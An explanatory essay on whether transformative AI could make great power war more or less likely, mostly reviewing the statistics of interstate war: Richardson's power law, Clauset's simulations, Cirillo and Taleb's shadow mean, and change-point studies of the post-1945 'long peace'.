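# Could transformative AI stabilize or destabilize great power conflict?

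## What would it mean for AI to prevent or cause a great power war?

Great powers are the few states with the most military power and political influence in their period. A great power war is one in which at least one great power fights directly on each side, as in the two world wars. There has not been one since 1945, or since 1953 if the Korean War counts. Some writers on international security expect advanced AI to deter attacks, others expect it to provoke them, and some doubt that it will much change the chance of another great power war.

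### Great powers and the long peace

Scholars agree more on what a great power is than on which states qualify. Levy (1994), in *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, identifies great powers by their high military capability relative to other states, ability to project force beyond their own borders, large role in international politics, and acceptance as great powers by other states. The Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of wars since 1816, keeps a list of "major powers" with dates of entry and exit. The United States enters in 1898 and China in 1950 in the version reprinted in *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002).

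How long the current peace has lasted depends on when China became a great power. The project's list counts China as one by the Korean War, and because Chinese troops fought American, British and French troops there, it classes the conflict as a great power war. The political scientist J. David Singer, who co-founded the project, questioned whether China had really acquired that status before the war. Sources also disagree about earlier wars. In *War and Peace*, Levy (2002) finds only three great power wars in the twentieth century, while Siverson and Ward's table lists six, including two border wars between Japan and the Soviet Union in 1938 and 1939.

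The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the years after 1945 the "long peace" in a 1986 article. He wrote that the Cold War had produced "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" of the century, as quoted in International Policy Digest. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, explains that Gaddis also listed the limited wars, revolutions and civil violence of those decades, along with the largest accumulation of weapons in history. He was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war for forty years, despite provocations that would probably have led to one in earlier times. He thought the system had arisen "without anyone's having designed it", a phrase that History News Network's *The Myth of the Liberal Order* uses to argue against crediting the liberal order for the peace. Many people credit nuclear weapons instead,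 which makes them the obvious precedent for claims about AI.

### What kind of AI, and how it could deter

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change economies and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, has no shared definition of AGI. But most of the definitions in it include human-level or better performance on a general range of valuable tasks, with some autonomy.

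The term "transformative AI" describes an effect rather than an ability, so AI can be transformative without being general. Systems that only find targets and steer aircraft, for example, could shift the military balance. According to *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), the fighting in Ukraine had made it clear by 2024 that drones would dominate future wars. The essay argues that using them well takes advanced AI and real-time feedback between combat units and the industries that supply their AI and drones.

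Deterrence means preventing an attack by making its expected losses exceed its expected gain. Suppose a government believes that an attack would succeed with probability *p*, values success at *G*, and expects losses of *C* whether or not it succeeds. If peace is worth zero, attacking is worthwhile only if *p* × *G* is larger than *C*. A defender can lower *p* by making the attack likely to fail (deterrence by denial) or raise *C* by threatening retaliation (deterrence by punishment). AI could raise or lower either *p* or *C*. Better air defences would lower *p*. A system that located an opponent's hidden missiles would lower *C*, because the opponent would have less left to retaliate with.

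All of these quantities are beliefs. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of the Kreps collection that even if an AI-enabled disarming strike is technically infeasible, the fear that a rival is close to having one could move a government to act first. A government that expects to be much weaker in five years also compares an attack today with a worsening peace, rather than a peace worth zero, so it may choose a preventive war even if it expects the war to be costly. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes one well-known version of this argument, in which a race to superintelligent AI invites preventive strikes unless the great powers deter each other with the threat of sabotage.

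### Frequency, severity and escalation

"AI will make great power war less likely" sounds like one claim, but people who say such things may have any of three quantities in mind: how often wars start, how many people they kill, or how readily a crisis turns into a war. A little notation keeps them apart. Let *c* be the number of serious crises between great powers in an average year, *e* the probability that a crisis becomes a war, and *m* the average number of deaths in a war. Then

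- the onset rate, meaning the expected number of new wars per year, is *c* × *e*;
- the expected number of deaths per year is *c* × *e* × *m*.

The historical record suggests that the frequency and severity of great power wars can change separately, and even in opposite directions. Levy finds that these wars averaged one per decade over the past five centuries but became much rarer over time. They also became more severe as they became rarer, culminating in the two world wars. The early twentieth century would therefore look like an improvement on the sixteenth if we considered only the number of wars.

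Gaddis's surprise was mainly about *e*. The Cold War had many crises, but none became an all-out war between the superpowers. American Diplomacy's *The New Cold War History* (1998) attributes this to nuclear weapons. Singer found that among disputes with a major power on each side, 14 percent escalated to war before 1939, and close to none have since 1946. Siverson and Ward object that Singer kept the later figure low by narrowing the set of states to exclude China, and with it the Korean War. The objection is fair, though one war among so many disputes would still leave a low rate. Escalation can also continue after a war begins, when a limited war becomes an unlimited one. In the notation above, that raises *m* without changing *e*.

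Arguments about AI concern different factors in the risk of great power war. Sarah Kreps, in the collection that carries her name, focuses on crises and how they go wrong. She locates the danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that AGI will not let any state safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, so nuclear weapons would still restrain great powers. He worries more about small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction, which could kill a great many people without a great power war. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar view of great powers for a different reason. It argues that AGI is unlikely to bring decisive victories, so governments that understand this should have little reason to start a preventive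 war over it. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that a lead in AI could weaken the nuclear restraint Fearon relies on.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters which quantity a writer means. Suppose a world has two great power wars per century, and that nine in ten of these wars kill 1 million people while one in ten kills 20 million. A new technology then halves how often wars start but raises the toll of the deadlier kind to 100 million.

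| | Without the technology | With the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Great power wars per century | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths in an ordinary war (9 in 10) | 1 million | 1 million |
| Deaths in the worst kind of war (1 in 10) | 20 million | 100 million |
| Average deaths per war | 2.9 million | 10.9 million |
| Expected deaths per century | 5.8 million | 10.9 million |
| Chance of a century with no such war | 14% | 37% |

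The last row assumes that wars arrive independently at a constant average rate. The technology prevents half the wars but nearly doubles the expected deaths. It would increase expected deaths as long as the worst war killed more than 49 million people. Yet the people living with the technology would usually think well of it, because their chance of a century without any great power war would more than double, and about nine centuries in ten would pass without the war that kills 100 million people.

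So a confident yes to "does AI prevent war?" does not answer "does AI make people safer from war?", or vice versa. The real case is harder than the example because *m* is very difficult to estimate when a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths.

### The Correlates of War data

Most of the statistical argument about whether war has declined relies on a single source, the Correlates of War project's interstate war data. In *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, Sarkees (2023) defines an interstate war as sustained combat between the organised armed forces of two or more states, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths among combatants within twelve months. Both sides must be capable of effective resistance, which excludes massacres. A state counts as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle deaths.

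The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025) also gives "state" a technical meaning. Before 1920, a country needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France to qualify. After 1920, it needed either membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations, or more than 500,000 people and missions from two major powers.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, counts 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. On average, a new one began every 1.91 years. The smallest caused 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum to count as a war, and the Second World War caused 16,634,907. That figure excludes civilians, who were most of that war's dead. The data cover 1816 to 2007 (Sarkees and Wayman 2010, *COW War Data, 1816*), so they do not include Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

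The figures are less exact than they look. According to the documentation for peacesciencer's *cow_war_inter*, a software version of the data, many battle-death entries are missing and ten wars have suspicious totals of exactly 1,000 or 1,001. Spagat and colleagues make the more basic objection that the list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, because a nineteenth-century country needed British and French recognition to count. The list also leaves out civil wars, including China's Taiping rebellion, in which tens of millions of people are thought to have died.

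These gaps matter less for the study of great powers, which are clearly states. The problem there is that the sample is very small. Siverson and Ward's table lists ten wars since 1816 with major powers on both sides.

AI may also cause this definition to miss some major conflicts. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued, in work that Spagat and colleagues discuss, that better military medicine means some soldiers who would have died are injured instead, which can keep a war below the threshold. Uncrewed weapons could have the same effect on a larger scale. Two great powers might wreck each other's drones, satellites and computer networks at enormous cost while losing fewer than 1,000 soldiers, and the catalogue would not count this as a war. An attack on a power grid that killed thousands of civilians would not add to the count of battle deaths either.

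### Peace as evidence

Levy distinguishes three things that a theory of war might explain: why war keeps recurring, why it is more common at some times than at others, and why a particular war began. The claim that AI keeps the peace concerns the second. Data sets don't record wars that were prevented, so testing this claim means comparing rates of war. The claim that AI caused a war may concern a single case. Historians might one day show from the archives that fear of a rival's AI project led a government to attack, but AI could still have made such wars less frequent overall by preventing others.

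The dispute about war statistics matters when comparing rates. In the invented example, the chance of eighty years without a great power war is 20 percent without the technology and 45 percent with it. Such a period would be only weak evidence that the technology had reduced the risk of war, since it would occur one time in five without the technology.

Few large wars have occurred since 1945, but Clauset argues that an unchanging process with fat-tailed war sizes (many small wars and rare, enormous ones) often produces quiet stretches like this one. He concludes that we can't yet tell from the statistics whether postwar efforts to prevent large wars work. But Spagat and colleagues, using a different catalogue with 252 wars, find strong evidence that conventional war declined after 1950.

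If Clauset is right, eighty years without a world war cannot show that nuclear weapons deterred one, and a few peaceful decades with advanced AI would be even weaker evidence of AI's effect. Spagat and colleagues may be right that there was a real change, but its cause can't be identified from the statistics alone. They date the change to around 1950 and connect it with the Korean War, from which both blocs learned how dangerous it was to overturn the status quo by force. But by then the United States had had the atomic bomb for five years and the Soviet Union for one, NATO was a year old, and China had just become communist.

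## Could the peace since 1945 be a run of luck?

The argument that the peace since 1945 could be luck goes back to the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953). Richardson studied the wars of 1820 to 1945 and claimed that wars start at random at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law, meaning that enormous wars are rare, but much more common than most people would guess. Neither claim involves alliances, weapons or trade. The no-change hypothesis is that the process that produces wars was the same before and after 1945. If this hypothesis and both of Richardson's claims are true, chance is enough to explain a long stretch without a huge war.

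### Richardson's two claims

Richardson thought that wars arrive as a Poisson process, meaning independently of one another at a constant average rate. If λ is the number of new wars in an average year, then

- the chance of no new war in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

Under this model, the chance of avoiding war for a given period depends only on the length of that period. Thirty years of peace make a war next year neither more likely (because one is "due") nor less likely (because peace has taken hold).

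As for sizes, he thought that the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−α), for all wars above some minimum size *x*₀. The exponent α sets how quickly wars thin out as they get larger. The probabilities have to add up to one, which fixes the constant. Adding up the probabilities of all wars larger than *x* then gives a more useful formula:

- the density at *x* is ((α − 1) / *x*₀) × (*x*₀ / *x*)^α;
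- the chance that a war above the minimum kills at least *x* people is (*x*₀ / *x*)^(α − 1).

Clauset fitted both parts of the model to his 95 interstate wars. The power law holds only for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and its best-fitting exponent is 1.53, give or take 0.07. To check the fit, he generated artificial data from the fitted model and compared them with the real wars. The artificial samples fitted worse than the real data 78 percent of the time for war sizes and 13 percent of the time for the gaps between wars. Researchers usually reject a model when this figure falls below 5 or 10 percent, so both parts pass.

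The timing of wars fits Richardson's model less well. The longest gap between wars in the data is 18 years. If wars began at random at a constant average rate of one every 1.91 years, a gap that long would appear in only about one in a hundred histories of this length. An analysis on a University of Oslo blog, which also dates a fall in the size of large wars to 1965, found that the gaps fit somewhat better if the rate varies over time. That departs from Richardson but gives little support to the idea of a lasting peace, because if the rate has always varied, the present quiet may be another temporary low.

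### Why the average war has no stable size

If α = 1.53 in the second size formula, a war of at least twice a given size is 2^(−0.53), or 0.69, times as likely as a war of at least that size, whatever size we start from. So a war at least twice as deadly is only about 31 percent less likely, and one at least ten times as deadly is about 70 percent less likely.

The average size of a war therefore depends mostly on the largest wars. Wars ten times as deadly are 70 percent rarer, but each kills ten times as many people, so together they add about three times as many deaths to the total. Each further tenfold step roughly triples the added deaths again. If no war can exceed some ceiling *M*, the average grows roughly as *M*^(2 − α) when α is below 2, and without a ceiling it is infinite. When α is above 2, the average levels off as the ceiling rises. With Clauset's exponent, a ceiling at the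 toll of the Second World War gives an average of about 300,000 deaths for wars above the threshold, and a ceiling ten times higher gives about 900,000. Yet half of these wars would kill fewer than about 26,000 people.

No war can kill more people than exist, so the true average death toll is finite. But the average for past wars is a poor guide to the average for future ones. It jumps whenever a record-breaking war occurs and then drifts down for decades, which looks like progress.

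Clauset illustrates this with an imaginary America in which heights follow a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking past them in random order would see very long runs of tiny people and might well conclude that giants had died out.

### How likely is another war on the scale of the Second World War?

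The Second World War's 16.6 million battle deaths are about 2,356 times the threshold of 7,061. With an exponent of 1.53, the chance that a war above the threshold gets that large is 2,356^(−0.53), or 1.6 percent. One new war every 1.91 years makes about 52 wars per century, and 51 in 95 of them, or about 28, pass the threshold. We should expect 28 × 0.016, or about 0.46, wars of that size per century. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.46), or about 37 percent.

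Clauset's own figure is 43 percent. It differs because he uses many estimates of the exponent instead of one. He repeatedly draws 95 wars at random from the real 95, allowing repeats, so some wars drop out. The Second World War is missing from more than a third of these samples. He fits the model to each sample and averages the answers. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used the same approach to allow for uncertainty about the exponent.

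The averaging raises the estimate because errors in the exponent do not cancel out:

| Exponent | Chance that a war above the threshold reaches 16.6 million deaths | Chance of at least one per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 1.53 | 1.6% | 37% |
| 1.60 | 0.9% | 23% |

Lowering the exponent by 0.07 adds 18 percentage points, while raising it by the same amount subtracts only 14. The average of the top and bottom rows is 39 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from other differences between samples, such as the threshold and the number of wars above it.

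At either 37 or 43 percent per century, the recent past looks ordinary. If the chance is 43 percent, eighty years without a war of this size should happen 64 percent of the time, and if it is 37 percent, 69 percent of the time. Both estimates are imprecise because the data contain only one such war.

### Replaying two centuries of war

People use "the long peace" to mean more than the absence of a third world war. Smaller wars, with tens or hundreds of thousands of battle deaths, have also been less common. Clauset tested whether this wider lull is unusual. He called a war "large" if it was in the top quarter of the record, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of those began between 1914 and 1939. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years.

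He then generated alternative histories in which nothing ever changes:

1. Keep the real starting years of all 95 wars.
2. Give each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, allowing repeats.
3. Look for a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.
4. Repeat many times and count how many histories contain one.

About 62 percent of them did. A burst as violent as 1914 to 1939, with ten or more large wars within 27 years, appeared in about 11 percent. The results were similar with other thresholds for a large war and in two versions of the simulation with more randomness. So on this test, the world wars were more surprising than the peace that followed.

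But the 62 percent is the chance of a quiet stretch *somewhere* in the 181 years. The chance of such quiet in the decades after the Second World War specifically is much lower. Of the 95 wars, 24 were large. The Correlates of War data include 38 interstate wars since 1946. If each had a 24-in-95 chance of being large, we would expect nearly ten large ones, and the chance of five or fewer would be only about 6 percent.

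Which figure is more relevant depends on why someone suspects a change. Someone who searches history for its quietest stretch is bound to find one, and should use the 62 percent figure. The 6 percent figure is more appropriate for someone who had an independent reason to expect a change in 1945, such as the atomic bomb. Even then the comparison is a little unfair, because the bomb arrived at the end of a world war, so any count that begins there excludes the worst years in the record. The strength of the evidence for a change therefore lies somewhere between what the two figures suggest.

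Clauset accepts that the rules governing war may have changed, but argues that any change can't have been dramatic. In an interview with Nautilus, he called himself an optimist and said that democracy, alliances, trade and international organisations all seem to reduce the risk of war, though not yet by enough to show up in the statistics. He added that each person's chance of dying in a war could have fallen even if the rate of war has been stable, because the world's population has grown so much.

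He suggested that people see a trend anyway because they overestimate their ability to understand complex systems (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). That may be so, but it would be equally true if the trend were real.

The no-change hypothesis can't hold for all of history either. Nautilus reports his calculation of how long the model would take to produce a war with a billion battle deaths. The median wait is 1,339 years, and the wait is under 11,000 years in 95 percent of cases. Human history is long enough that such a war should probably have happened already. Clauset infers that the rules of conflict did change at some point, only not within the past two hundred years. (For most of that history there weren't a billion people to kill, which is one obvious way in which the rules have changed.)

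The simulation pools every interstate war in the world, which is its most important limit for the study of great powers. Clauset raises the possibility that Europe became more peaceful while Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became less so, and that the two trends roughly offset each other. If so, the great powers could have changed a great deal without affecting the global totals.

### Two thousand years of conflict

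*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion from a much longer and rougher record. It covers 565 conflicts from the year 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties, counting civilians. The record includes interstate wars, civil wars, and mass killing by a few dictatorships, such as Stalin's and Mao's. Its tail is nearly as fat as Clauset's, with an exponent of about 1.67 in his notation, so the average size again appears to be infinite.

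Cirillo and Taleb's main contribution is a way to work out the true average, given that no war can kill more people than are alive. Let *L* be the smallest conflict they count, *H* the world's population (7.2 billion in 2015) and *Y* the number of casualties, scaled up to what the same share of today's population would be. They replace *Y* with

- *Z* = *L* − *H* × log((*H* − *Y*) / (*H* − *L*)).

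For ordinary wars, *Z* is almost the same as *Y*. The two differ noticeably only when the death toll is a large share of humanity. A war that killed half the world (3.6 billion people) would have a *Z* of about 5 billion, and one that killed nine-tenths (6.5 billion) would have a *Z* of 16.6 billion. Because *Z* has no upper limit, they can fit the standard formulas for extreme events to it, then convert the fitted curve back into casualties. The resulting curve looks like a power law across the range of wars that have happened, but it stops at *H*, so it has a finite average, which they call the "shadow mean".

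For conflicts with more than 145,000 adjusted casualties, the average in the historical record is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. The ratio varies between 1.85 and 2.88 depending on the threshold. The gap exists because two thousand years is too short a period to include a representative share of the worst wars the curve allows. Taleb (2020) notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that between 90 and 97 percent of conflicts are smaller than the average. The average of a typical run of wars will therefore be lower than the average of the process that produces them.

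Cirillo and Taleb tested the shadow mean, which depends heavily on wars larger than any yet seen. Assuming a world population of 9 billion moves it only to 40.4 million. When they randomly deleted up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, 100,000 times over, the tail stayed fat enough to imply an infinite mean in more than 99 percent of cases. These tests address bad data well, but they can't show whether the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest wars on record, where there are no data.

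In their unadjusted data, conflicts with at least 5 million casualties occurred every 93 years on average. For 10 million casualties, the average wait was 133 years in the 2015 paper and 136 in Taleb's book, and individual waits typically differed from the average by more than a century. If the average is 136 years and conflicts occur at random, the chance of eighty years without one is about 56 percent. Adjusting for population growth, as the next section discusses, shortens the average wait to 52 years and lowers that chance to 21 percent, which is still too high to conclude that such conflicts have become less frequent.

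Cirillo and Taleb looked for a trend in the frequency of conflicts using only the 504 since 1500, because so many earlier ones are missing. They divided the period into intervals and couldn't reject the hypothesis that a conflict was equally likely to fall in any of them. They write at one point that the data are neither for nor against a structural change, but elsewhere they conclude that humanity has been "as violent as usual", which a failure to find a trend does not establish.

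Their data are also less suited to studying great power war than violence in general. One of the deadliest events in the set, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, was a civil war, and there is little reason to expect nuclear deterrence or AI to have much effect on civil wars like it. The rebellion killed an estimated 13 million people, though Cirillo and Taleb say the real toll could be ten times smaller.

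Taleb offers a historical warning that doesn't rely on statistics. In the late 1850s, the English historian H. T. Buckle declared that war was plainly in decline, citing nearly forty years of peace before the most recent hostilities, but the two world wars followed within a century.

### How wars become large

Richardson described the sizes of wars but did not explain them. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism. It compares each year's battle deaths with the previous year's in civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. The most common result was no change, partly because the data often spread a war's total evenly over its years. Otherwise, deaths were about as likely to rise as to fall. Each further year of war carried roughly a 10 percent risk that deaths would double and a 1 percent risk that they would rise tenfold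 or more.

A war that grows by multiplication can go from small to enormous after only a few bad years. Very large civil wars tended to subside, perhaps because a single country has limited people and resources. Large interstate wars were as likely to keep growing as to shrink, however big they already were.

When Clauset and colleagues simulated interstate wars without escalation, they got too few large ones. When they added escalation, the simulated sizes closely matched those of the past two centuries. But only 18 interstate wars in the data lasted more than a year, so they had to borrow the escalation pattern from civil wars, start interstate wars at 20 times the size, and let them escalate twice as fast. Escalation of this kind could therefore have produced Richardson's power law, but the evidence that it did is weak.

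If they are right, each new war between states would still have the same small chance of running out of control, even if wars became less frequent. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made this a central theme of his book *Only the Dead* (2019), in which he examines separately whether states start fewer conflicts and whether those conflicts have become less likely to grow.

To measure how readily states start conflicts, Braumoeller counted conflicts relative to the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight each other. This excludes pairs such as Bolivia and Mongolia, which have neither a reason nor a way to fight. If he had divided by all possible pairs, growth from 50 states to 200 would have raised the denominator from 1,225 to 19,900, and war would seem to decline by 94 percent even if the number of wars each year stayed the same. Clauset avoids dividing by pairs for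 this reason. On Braumoeller's measure, the Cold War was more prone to conflict than any other period since the Napoleonic Wars except the two world wars. The rate fell after the Cold War ended, but only to about its late nineteenth-century level.

To study escalation, he fitted power laws to the sizes of wars before and after the Second World War and found no significant difference between their slopes. He concluded that a small war is as likely as ever to become a huge one. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, he calculated that if states go on fighting 50 wars per century, there is a 13 percent chance that at least one will kill more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. That is about one war in 360. Clauset's single fit gives a slightly higher chance of a war with 70 million battle deaths, a little under 20 percent per century.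 The two estimates are expected to be close because both men extend a very similar curve.

In a review of *Only the Dead*, the economist Michael Spagat is fairly convinced that the rate at which states start conflicts has not fallen steadily since 1816, but he calls the book's case about war sizes "weak and confused". Braumoeller failed to find a difference between two slopes, and then treated the two distributions as identical. With so few large wars, a test could easily miss a real difference. Even if the slopes are identical, the share of wars that reach the power-law range, which starts at 7,061 deaths, might differ. If half as many wars now passed that threshold, half as many would reach any larger size, and the slope would be the same.

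Spagat also objects that Braumoeller extends his curve to wars a hundred or even a thousand times larger than any in the data. He accepts extrapolation in principle but thinks it calls for more modesty. The same caution applies to Clauset's calculation about a war with a billion battle deaths, though Clauset told Nautilus that nobody should treat it as a prediction.

### Pinker's reply

Much of this work was a response to the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argued that most kinds of violence have declined. His critics often describe him as claiming that humanity has been growing steadily more peaceful and will continue to. Pinker replies that he never claimed the decline was steady or guaranteed.

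Spagat, who is broadly sympathetic to Pinker, agrees that this is a misreading. He describes Pinker's decline of war as "jagged, reversible and mostly post-1945". In this account, human nature has barely changed and still has a dark side, but its surroundings have changed, especially through the growth of trade and of states strong enough to keep order. Pinker also knew about fat tails. He wrote in 2012 that a war with 100 million deaths was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely", citing the mathematics of power laws as a reason.

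Pinker's reply answers some of the criticism. A decline that began mostly after 1945 is consistent with Braumoeller's finding that states have not become steadily less inclined to start conflicts since 1816, and with the possibility of another enormous war. But whether anything changed around the middle of the twentieth century is still in question, and Pinker's claim is so modest that it is hard to test. An uneven, reversible decline and a run of luck would both produce long quiet periods with occasional disasters, so eighty years of peace can do little to distinguish them. Pinker needs other evidence, either from the rest of the record, including the many smaller wars, or about the causes he thinks are at work.

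## What is the evidence that war has declined?

Clauset showed that an unchanging process could have produced the relative quiet since 1945, but not that one did. Other researchers have looked directly for a change in either the size of wars or how often they start, and most find one around the middle of the twentieth century. But the evidence is much stronger for small and medium-sized wars than for the largest ones, which cause most war deaths.

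### How to look for a break in fat-tailed data

A change point is a date when the statistical properties of a series shift. A simple way to find one is to compare the averages before and after every possible date and pick the date with the biggest difference. With war deaths, this method mostly picks out the world wars, because they dominate the average.

Taking logarithms avoids this problem. If the death tolls *x* of wars above a minimum size *x*₀ follow a power law with exponent α, then log(*x* / *x*₀) has an average of 1 / (α − 1). This average is finite even when the average number of deaths is infinite, so it can be meaningfully compared before and after each date.

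The statistician Nils Lid Hjort split the 51 wars in Clauset's power-law range into two periods in the University of Oslo blog post that dated a change to 1965. He took the logarithm of each war's battle deaths divided by the range's lower threshold. The average was 2.22 for the 37 wars before the American escalation in Vietnam and 1.08 for the 14 wars from then on, so the estimated exponent rose from 1.45 to 1.93. About 11 percent of wars above the threshold would reach a million battle deaths with the first exponent, compared with about 1 percent with the second.

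The p-value, meaning the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, was 0.007. But that figure would be right only if Hjort had chosen 1965 in advance. He chose it because the difference was largest there, and even a random series has some date where the difference is largest. His general test for a change anywhere in the series was not significant, and a version tuned to detect a single break gave a p-value of 0.06. His colleague Céline Cunen warned in *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), that the date was not "bomb-proof".

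### When did wars become smaller?

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, extended the search to all 95 interstate wars. Clauset fitted his power law only to the larger ones. They used a formula that covers the small wars too, so that every war helps to locate the change, and they treated its date as unknown. Hjort (2022), in *The CAS Year*, a set of slides, gives a formula of this kind. The probability that a war kills at most *z* people is

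- [*u* / (1 + *u*)]^*a*, where *u* = ((*z* − 1,000) / μ)^θ.

For very large wars, this is nearly a power law, with θ in place of α − 1. The other two parameters, μ and *a*, let the curve bend to fit smaller wars.

Cunen (2018), in *Wars and Whales*, her doctoral thesis, explains how they estimated the date:

1. For each possible date, fit the formula separately to the wars before and after it, and record how probable the two fitted curves make the real data.
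2. Take the date with the highest probability as the best estimate.
3. For every other date, simulate many histories in which the change really happened then. Rule the date out if these histories rarely favour some other date as strongly as the real data do.

The best estimate for the break was 1950, the year the Korean War began, but the third step did not rule out many other dates. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. The clearest change was a fall in the upper quartile, the size that only a quarter of wars exceed (p = 0.022). The change in the median was not significant.

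Cunen points out that the method assumes exactly one abrupt change, so it produces a date even if there was no change. Her main reason for thinking this change is real is the significant fall in the upper quartile. She also writes that she and her colleagues should perhaps have first tested whether the series was uniform, which is closer to what Clauset did.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, assumed neither a single change nor a particular formula. They included civil wars, colonial wars and wars between non-state groups as well as wars between states. Their method divides history into stretches and compares the whole distribution of war sizes in each, paying extra attention to the largest wars. Adding a break always improves the fit, so the method charges a penalty for each one and looks for the division that minimises

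- (the total misfit within the stretches) + (the penalty for the number of breaks).

Fagan and colleagues first tested methods for finding breaks on artificial power-law data, where they knew the right answer. Many standard methods failed badly, and one found at least 50 breaks in a series with a single break. The two best versions also made frequent errors. When there was no break, one reported three or more in about 64 percent of trials, and the other correctly reported none in only about 55 percent. Fagan and colleagues therefore put most trust in dates on which the two versions agreed.

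The paper found breaks in the Correlates of War data in 1913 and 1946. An earlier version, *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), rounds these to about 1910 and 1950. Possible breaks in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s appeared in some versions of the data. Cirillo and Taleb's adjustment for the maximum size of a war made little difference. Wars between non-state groups showed no break, which is reassuring because it means the method does not find one everywhere.

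The two main dates fall on either side of the world wars, so the second is good evidence that wars became smaller than they had been between 1913 and 1946, but not that they became smaller than in the nineteenth century. Clauset could easily accept this, since in his simulations the violence of 1914 to 1939 was more surprising than the relative peace that followed.

Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, instead looked at how the proportions of wars of different sizes changed. He found some evidence of a decline from 1947. Spagat and colleagues summarise his result as a probability of at least 0.66 that the risk of dying in battle fell.

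### Have wars become rarer?

If wars stayed the same size but started half as often, the world would be much safer, but a test of war sizes would not detect the change. Spagat and colleagues therefore examined how often wars start, using Project Mars, the political scientist Jason Lyall's database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. In these wars, organised armies fought each other directly and at least 500 people died on the battlefield.

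Of these wars, 203 began in the 151 years up to 1950, or about 1.34 a year. At that rate we would expect 82 in the next 61 years, but there were only 49. If wars arrive as a Poisson process and the rate did not change, the probability of 49 or fewer is less than 0.0001.

The decline shrinks as the wars get larger. The expected numbers below come from applying the earlier rate to the later period:

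| Soldiers killed | Wars, 1800–1950 | Expected, 1951–2011 | Actual, 1951–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number in the database | 203 | 82 | 49 |
| More than 4,178 (the median) | 98 | 40 | 28 |
| More than 100,000 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

For wars above the median, the p-value is a little over 0.03, which is fairly good evidence of a decline. Wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed show no sign of a decline, but this is weak evidence that nothing changed. Only four such wars were expected, so only a count of zero would have been statistically significant.

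The comparison also depends on which earlier period we choose. In Project Mars, about 1.5 wars began each year in the nineteenth century, 1.04 from 1900 to 1950, and 0.8 after that. So about two-thirds of the fall happened in the first half of the twentieth century, and nuclear weapons can't have caused that part. When Spagat and colleagues compared the years after 1950 only with the half-century before, the p-value rose to 0.07.

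The largest wars followed a different pattern. Three wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers began before 1900, seven began between 1900 and 1950, and four began from 1951 to 2011. At the 1900 to 1950 rate, about eight would have begun in that last period. Wars this large have therefore become rarer only compared with the first half of the twentieth century, and there have been too few of them to be confident even of that.

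A p-value is not the probability that war declined, so Spagat and colleagues also did a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a belief about the rate of war and updates it with new data. The probability that the rate had fallen was 91 percent when they based the starting belief on the years 1800 to 1950, and 79 percent when they based it on 1900 to 1950. For wars with more than about 30,000 soldiers killed, the result was ambiguous, and with some estimates of the death tolls it leaned against a decline.

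### The wars that the older data leave out

In Project Mars, the rate of wars in the nineteenth century was nearly twice the rate after 1950, but in the Correlates of War interstate data it was only half the post-1950 rate. The main reason is that Correlates of War required states to be recognized by Britain and France. According to Spagat and colleagues, its list for 1816 to 1913 has 16 wars among Europeans, 12 between Europeans and others, and ten with no Europeans involved. The list has no war involving China before 1884, so it omits the Opium Wars that China fought against Britain decades earlier. The interstate data also exclude the American, Russian and Spanish civil wars, in which large conventional armies fought.

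These omissions make the past look more peaceful than it was. Of the 20 deadliest wars that are in Project Mars but not in the Correlates of War interstate data, half took place in the nineteenth century and only three after 1950. The Correlates of War project also made recent decades look deadlier by putting the death toll of the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s at more than twice the likely figure, which made it the third-largest war in the data.

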